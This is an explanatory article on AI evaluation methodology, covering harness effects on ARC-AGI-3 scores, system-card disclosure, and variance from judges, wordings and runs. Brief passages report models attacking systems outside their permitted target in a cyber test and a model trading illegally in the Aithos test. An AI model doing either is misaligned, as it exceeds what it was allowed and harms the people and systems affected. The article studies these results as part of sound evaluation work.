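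ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on its test with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% with the standard one.

ARC Prize published more detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

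| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in the context window. The gap is not a wording effect, because the games were the same and the text the model receives differs only in how much of its own earlier work it can use.

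The four rows also show why testers should not vary one feature at a time. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24.1 points in the standard harness, but effort changed the score by at most 1.5 points in the adapted harness, partly because the scores had almost no room to rise. A tester who varied only the effort in the standard harness might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not do much better than 62.7%.

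OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own. The technology site Noqta reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to Noqta, the official harness recorded the model's moves but not the ideas behind them, and deleted the oldest text when a conversation exceeded about 175,000 characters. As a result, the model lost its earliest discoveries about how each game worked. OpenAI turned on both settings together, so the higher score does not show how much each contributed.

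To isolate the effect of wording, a tester has to keep the tools, memory, effort and time limit fixed. Repeating the comparison in a second harness would show whether the effect depends on the harness. For example, a reminder to write down what it has learned might help a model a lot when its notes are its only memory, but hardly at all when the harness preserves everything.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suit different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads that comparison with 81.2%, according to Faisal. A risk assessor would want the adapted score, because a capable attacker can also build software to suit a particular model. If the games had been cyberattacks, a test of GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness at medium effort would have missed more than half of what the model could do.

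### What evaluators disclose

Developers publish most of their results on dangerous capabilities in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. To deal with refusals, some developers test a special version of the model. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, included results from versions trained to be helpful without the usual restrictions. In its 2025 card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI described using custom training, prompting and other software to bring out the model's abilities, but called the results a lower bound on the risk, since more elicitation would probably reveal more.

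Capabilities and safeguards are increasingly treated separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the structure of OpenAI's card for those two models. The card assesses biological and cyber threats in one part and covers safeguards, including their resistance to bypass attempts, in another. This separation prevents readers from mistaking a refusal for inability and lets them see how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

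Headline figures often leave out the test conditions. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gives the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 but omits the 62.7% and doesn't mention the harness. It also reports a test of whether models attack systems outside their permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had safeguards, they could explain part of the improvement.

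Evaluators have no common standard for what to report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), attributes the variation in reporting partly to the different roles and interests of developers, government agencies, outside evaluators and independent researchers, and proposes principles that could apply to all of them. The AI Security Institute has its own researchers record negative results as well as positive ones. Recording both helps with selection bias, because a best score of 31% means something different after five attempts than after fifty.

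Another safeguard is to write down the plan before testing starts. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in *PREP-Eval* for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. Elicitation is hard to plan in detail because testers decide what to try next based on what has just failed. But they could commit beforehand to a search budget, a rule for stopping, a way of counting refusals and a set of tasks reserved for the final score.

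Evaluators have good reason to keep successful prompts secret, but they can still disclose how many prompts they tried, how they chose among them, whether the reported score came from new tasks, and which tools the model had. Few of these details would help an attacker. With them, readers can tell whether a low score followed a serious search or a handful of attempts.

METR also asks evaluators to explain each failure on the test set and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Evaluators may overlook such improvements, so METR recommends checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score. If the second team beats it by a wide margin, the original score was well below the model's maximum, and any safety decision that relied on it needs review.

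## Total evaluation error and how many wordings a test needs

Testers who want a model's average result over ordinary wordings, not its best one, have to decide how many wordings to include. The number depends on how much uncertainty the wording adds compared with other sources, such as the choice of items or judge. Survey researchers compare sources of error using a framework called *total survey error*, which covers the ways a poll's result can differ from the truth, including who was missing from the sample, who refused to answer and how the question was phrased. Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020) adapted it to big data in *Total error in a big data world*, and Messing (2026) adapts it to AI tests, under the name *total evaluation error*, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

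The method splits the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source, and uses them to predict how uncertain the final score would be with more items, wordings, judges or runs. The mathematics, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* also applies it to AI tests.

Total evaluation error doesn't cover every kind of error. A toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech can have very small error bars and still be misleading. Like the multitrait-multimethod models used in surveys, the method also can't detect a bias that shifts every score equally.

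### Judges and wording in a safety test

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety test published by MLCommons, which also funded his work. He collected four models' answers to 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. After he dropped three refusals, 141 answers remained, and each counted as one item. Three language models then judged whether each answer was safe. Each judge rated every item eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

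The verdicts can vary for several reasons:

- **Items:** some answers are safer than others.
- **Judges:** one judge may be more lenient than another on all items.
- **Item by judge:** two equally lenient judges may disagree about which answers are safe.
- **Wordings:** one version of the instructions may produce more "safe" verdicts on all items.
- **Item by wording:** a wording may make some answers look safer and others less safe.
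- **Runs:** the same judge may give a different verdict when it sees the same text again.

Temperature can also have an overall effect, and wordings and temperatures can affect each judge differently.

Differences in leniency among the three judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the final average. The item-by-judge interaction contributed 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5%.

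In an earlier draft of the paper, the item-by-judge interaction accounts for 43.9% of the variance of a single verdict, not of the average. Averaging over 141 items and three judges divides the item-by-judge variance by 423, but divides the variance in leniency by only three. If both drafts used the same data, leniency made up less than 1% of the variance of a single verdict but became the largest source of uncertainty in the average because averaging reduced it far less.

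The earlier draft treated the three judges as fixed and recommended adding items first, while the revision treats them as a sample of the judges a tester could have chosen and finds that adding judges helps most. The first approach is suitable if a score means "the share of answers that these three judges call safe". Readers usually want to know whether the answers are safe, so the second is better for them. However, three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ in leniency.

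### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

A judge may also favour a particular model, perhaps because it likes that model's style. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with nine judges, who gave 350,000 scores from 0 to 5 to answers from 14 models, each with three prompt set-ups. If a judge likes a model's style, it will probably like it on new items too, so adding items does not remove the bias. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed:

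*S* / (*S* + *J*)

Here *S* is the variance due to real differences between the models, and *J* is the variance due to judges favouring different models. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the limit was 0.60, so *J* was two-thirds as large as *S*. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.80, which would take 25 judges with 30 items.

These numbers depend heavily on which judges are included. Anand had deliberately added a weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. On the other three sets of items, a single current judge could reach 0.80.

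Asking the same judge again helps only if its verdicts vary at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in two small judges' scores was noise between runs, so repeating the runs would have helped considerably. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, nine of twelve judges were consistent enough with one run, but each had its own bias, so more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar problem when models from seven providers scored the same texts. On average, agreed-on differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores.

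Repeated runs can also look more consistent than they are. When Anand first repeated the judgments, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the software was returning the saved first reply. A tester who overlooked this would have concluded that the judges' verdicts almost never changed.

### Why the wording effect was so small

Messing reworded only the judges' instructions, after the tested models had answered. His figure of less than 0.5% therefore does not measure how the models would have responded to differently worded requests, and it does not contradict the large wording effects found in other tests.

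The wordings were also close paraphrases, which kept the task, answer format and scoring the same. Messing notes that paraphrases written by a language model may be more alike than those people would write, so his figures may underestimate the effect of wording.

His analysis of the general knowledge test MMLU shows how much the choice of wordings matters. Four prompts with the same answer format contributed 2.7% of the variance of the final average. A fifth did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Including this prompt and marking those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. One bad prompt can have a large effect because variance depends on squared differences. If a model scores 85% with each of four prompts and 40% with a fifth, adding the fifth raises the standard deviation between prompts from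 zero to 20 percentage points.

Leaving out the fifth prompt makes sense if the goal is to measure the effect of paraphrasing. But a company whose staff write their own prompts would want to know that forgetting one instruction can ruin the result.

Researchers also disagree about how much a paraphrase may change the original prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested LLM judges on prompts varied with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They argue that rewriting whole sentences or reordering the scoring criteria creates a new measuring instrument. By that standard, some of Messing's wordings would be too different to count as versions of the same prompt.

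A second study provides weaker evidence of a small prompt effect than its estimate suggests. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 models to rate teaching from transcripts of primary school maths lessons. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, and split the squared error into its sources. The prompt's overall effect accounted for only 2% of the variation in error, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 58%. The three prompts also used different strategies, such as asking the model to reason step by step, rather than paraphrasing the same request.

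The interactions were larger. A further 14% came from combinations of model, prompt and transcript, meaning that a prompt helped some models with some lessons and hurt in other cases. Excluding the unexplained remainder, the components that involved the prompt add up to roughly 24%. A small overall effect can therefore hide many changes in individual answers, as it did in several benchmark studies.

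The table adds a study of creative tasks by Haase and colleagues, which Messing cites as a contrast to his own results.

| Study | What changed in the prompt | Variation explained | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | Paraphrases of the judges' instructions | Variance of the final average | Under 0.5% |
| Messing, MMLU | Wording, with the same answer format | Variance of the final average | 2.7% |
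| Messing, MMLU | The same, plus a prompt without the format instruction | Variance of the final average | 70% |
| Hardy and Kim | Prompting strategy | Squared error against pupils' learning | 2%, or roughly 24% with interactions |
| Haase and colleagues | Prompts for creative tasks | Variance of scores | 36% |

Each of these percentages is a share of a different total, so they are not directly comparable. A tester needs to measure the wording effect in points, using the kinds of wording that the result is meant to cover.

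### The error formula

Suppose a model answers *I* items in *P* wordings, with *R* runs of each combination. Let *A* be the variance between items, *B* the variance between wordings, *C* the item-by-wording variance and *D* the variance between runs. If the items and wordings are random samples, the standard error of the average score is:

√(*A*/*I* + *B*/*P* + *C*/(*I* × *P*) + *D*/(*I* × *P* × *R*))

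The error from each source of variation shrinks only when the tester takes more samples of that source. Adding items does not reduce *B*/*P*, and adding runs reduces only the last term.

In this invented example, a test has 200 items and *A* is 0.16, *B* is 0.0025, *C* is 0.02 and *D* is 0.05. With this *B*, scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table compares three designs with one run per combination.

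| Source | One wording | Ten wordings spread over the items | Ten wordings on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| Wordings | 0.00250 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Item by wording | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 |
| Runs | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00003 |
| **Total variance** | 0.00365 | 0.00140 | 0.00109 |
| **Standard error** | 6.0 points | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |
| **Answers needed** | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |

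Wording makes up about 1% of the variance of a single answer, but 68% of the variance of the average when the tester uses one wording.

The usual error bars would miss this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate them by treating the items as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. They reflect differences between items and random variation in the answers, but a single wording affects all the items, so its effect doesn't show up in the differences between them. In the example, they would give a standard error of 3.4 points instead of 6.0. A 95% confidence interval based on 3.4 would contain the true average over wordings only about 73% of the time.

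A larger test makes this worse. With 2,000 items and one wording, the item-based standard error falls to 1.1 points, while the real error is still 5.1. A 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the target value only about 32% of the time. Messing found a milder version of this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000.

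Running the single wording ten times on each of the 200 items would also require 2,000 answers but reduce the standard error only from 6.0 to 5.9 points.

### A split ballot with no extra answers

The middle design in the table is a split ballot of items. A tester can run one as follows:

1. Collect ten wordings without looking at their scores, and check with readers that they ask for the same thing.
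2. Shuffle the 200 items and assign 20 to each wording. If the items cover several subjects, divide each subject evenly between the wordings.
3. Run each item once in its assigned wording, and average all the scores.
4. Calculate the average score for each wording, take the standard deviation of the ten averages, and divide it by √10 to get the standard error.

In the example, the ten averages would typically have a standard deviation of about 11.8 points, which gives a standard error of 3.7. The tester does not need to know the variance components in advance.

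The design is good for estimating the overall average but poor for comparing wordings. With only 20 items each, two wordings could easily differ by 15 points by chance. To find out which wordings cause trouble, the tester has to run all of them on the same items.

If more items are available, using them is better than repeating the old ones. Spreading ten wordings over 2,000 different items would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 for running all ten on the same 200 items. When Messing simulated ways to allocate a fixed budget on MMLU, the best plan was to use all the items before adding wordings.

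Wording effects that differ between models also make comparisons between them less certain. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, by treating the harness as a wording. A model's score varied between harnesses with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, beyond any effect common to all models. This variation alone could produce a gap of almost 10 points between two equally good models. The leaderboard's error bars counted only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the error bars also included variation between harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

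### How many wordings are enough

In the example, most of the benefit comes from the first ten wordings.

| Number of wordings | Standard error when spread over 200 items | Standard error when all run on every item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 4.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 3.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |

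The number of wordings a test needs depends on how much scores vary between wordings and on how many items the test has. If scores under different wordings had a standard deviation of only 1 point, a single wording would give a standard error of 3.5 points, and more wordings would hardly reduce it. Large tests need more wordings than small ones, because wording accounts for a larger share of their remaining uncertainty. In the spread design, the example test needs nine wordings with 200 items and 87 with 2,000 to keep the variance from wording to no more than a quarter of the variance from everything else.

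The tester first needs an estimate of how much results vary between wordings. Messing recommends a pilot study with at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs, or 450 answers. He checked a similar pilot by using a small part of a larger study of political ideology to predict the variance of the full study's average. The prediction was within 6% for one scoring method and about 25% too low for the other.

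Three wordings may be enough to show which source of error is largest, but they give a very rough estimate of the wording effect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges' instructions. If the standard deviation across three wordings is 5 points, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 31 points, even if the tester has measured each wording's average perfectly. With ten wordings, it runs from about 3 to 9. A pilot that finds no difference between three wordings is therefore a weak reason to use only one.

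### Why a standard test finds false differences

The same problem can produce false discoveries when a researcher compares two messages. In Helm and Priebe's experiment with simulated shoppers, both sets of phrasings described the same sneakers. With 50 shoppers and five phrasings in each set, a standard test called the sign test still found a difference in 54% to 71% of trials for seven of the ten models, instead of the expected rate of about 5%.

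The sign test counts how many shoppers prefer each message. With 50 shoppers, it treats a split of 33 to 17 or wider as too rare to be due to chance, but such splits are common when one phrasing sways many shoppers at once. If the shoppers' results have a correlation of 0.45, 50 shoppers provide only about as much information as two independent ones (50 / (1 + 49 × 0.45) ≈ 2.2).

With few wordings, one unusually appealing phrasing can make a whole set look better. Using more wordings shrinks this false difference but does not fix the sign test. When Helm and Priebe used ten phrasings per set instead of five, the rate of false alarms hardly changed for most models. The extra phrasings reduce both the shared effect and each shopper's individual quirks, so the shoppers still tend to favor the same set.

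Their solution is a permutation test:

1. Pair each phrasing of the first message with one of the second, and calculate the difference in average interest across all the shoppers.
2. Average these differences.
3. Swap the two messages at random within each pair, recalculate the average, and repeat this many times.
4. Report a difference if no more than 5% of the shuffled averages are as large as the original one, in either direction.

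With 50 shoppers, this test gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of trials for the nine models that did not always say "yes".

More wordings also made real differences easier to detect. With 50 shoppers and 100 answers from each shopper per message, Helm and Priebe could use 5 wordings with 20 runs each or 20 wordings with 5 runs each. For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of trials with 5 wordings and in every trial with 20.

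Even that 49% is probably too high. Five pairs can be swapped in only 32 ways. Swapping none and swapping all both give an average as large as the original, so the smallest possible share is 2/32, or 6.25%, and a test with a 5% threshold should never find a difference. Helm and Priebe's program shuffles at random instead of going through all 32 cases, which probably explains why it sometimes found one. This test needs at least six pairs, for which the smallest possible share is 2/64, or about 3%.

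A researcher can avoid part of the problem by using the same sentences for both products and changing only "sneakers" to "boots". A phrasing that makes shoppers keener then helps both products about equally.

### Correcting the results afterwards

Some testers try to remove a bias from the scores instead of using more wordings. The simplest way is to run each comparison in both orders. Anand had judges choose the better of two answers, and models won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. Averaging the two orders cancels this advantage while keeping the benefits of direct comparison. Judges agreed much more about which models were better when they compared answers directly than when they scored them from 0 to 5.

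As with rotated answers in a poll, though, averaging cannot recover a preference that the judge never showed. In a pilot by Messing, Claude Haiku chose the second answer 92% of the time. If a judge did that in both orders, it could prefer the same answer both times in at most 16% of pairs. The other pairs would each average 50%, which looks like a tie but contains no information about quality.

*Calibration* adjusts the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues replaced the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and measured the probability the model still gave each answer. They then used these probabilities to correct for the same bias on real questions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 when the question is "N/A", and gives them 0.6 and 0.4 on a real question. Dividing the second pair by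 the first gives 0.86 and 1.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

A meaningless input can have a bias of its own, so researchers later looked for better comparisons. Fei and colleagues (2023) used random words from the test's own texts, and Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the model's average answer over a batch of real questions. The second approach can go wrong when one answer really is more common. About 94% of the verdicts in Messing's safety test were "safe", and a correction that pushed the average towards an even split would turn some correct verdicts into errors.

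Calibration also requires the probability of each answer, so testers can't use it on a model that returns only text. It suits questions with short, fixed answers much better than tests in which an agent takes many actions.

Whether a correction removes error depends on the target quantity, as does the choice of scoring method. In a test of chemistry knowledge, correcting for a model's preference for option A makes the score more accurate. But if a company's product will show users whatever option the model picks, the corrected score doesn't measure the product's performance, because the preference will affect the answers users see.

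An accurate average can still hide a dependence on wording. In the Aithos test, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading averages 65% over the four company names, but it ranges from 43% with one name to 88% with another. That range is more useful to a safety tester than the average.

Averaging over judges has the same weakness. When Messing asked three models to compare the political ideology of two answers, one chose the first answer in 5–15% of cases, another in 22–34% and the third in 55–71%. He describes their average of 34% as a mixture of "three incompatible answers". A wider confidence interval would not help, because the judges apparently did not apply the same standard.

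The variation can also show which verdicts need checking. In another test, Messing compared judges with nine people who had assessed which country each of 50 answers favoured. A single combination of judge, prompt and temperature agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to about 80%. The judges' agreement with people was 100% on the third of answers where the verdicts varied least between combinations, but 54.6% on the third where they varied most. A tester who keeps the separate results, and not just their average, can send the answers with the most varied verdicts to human reviewers.
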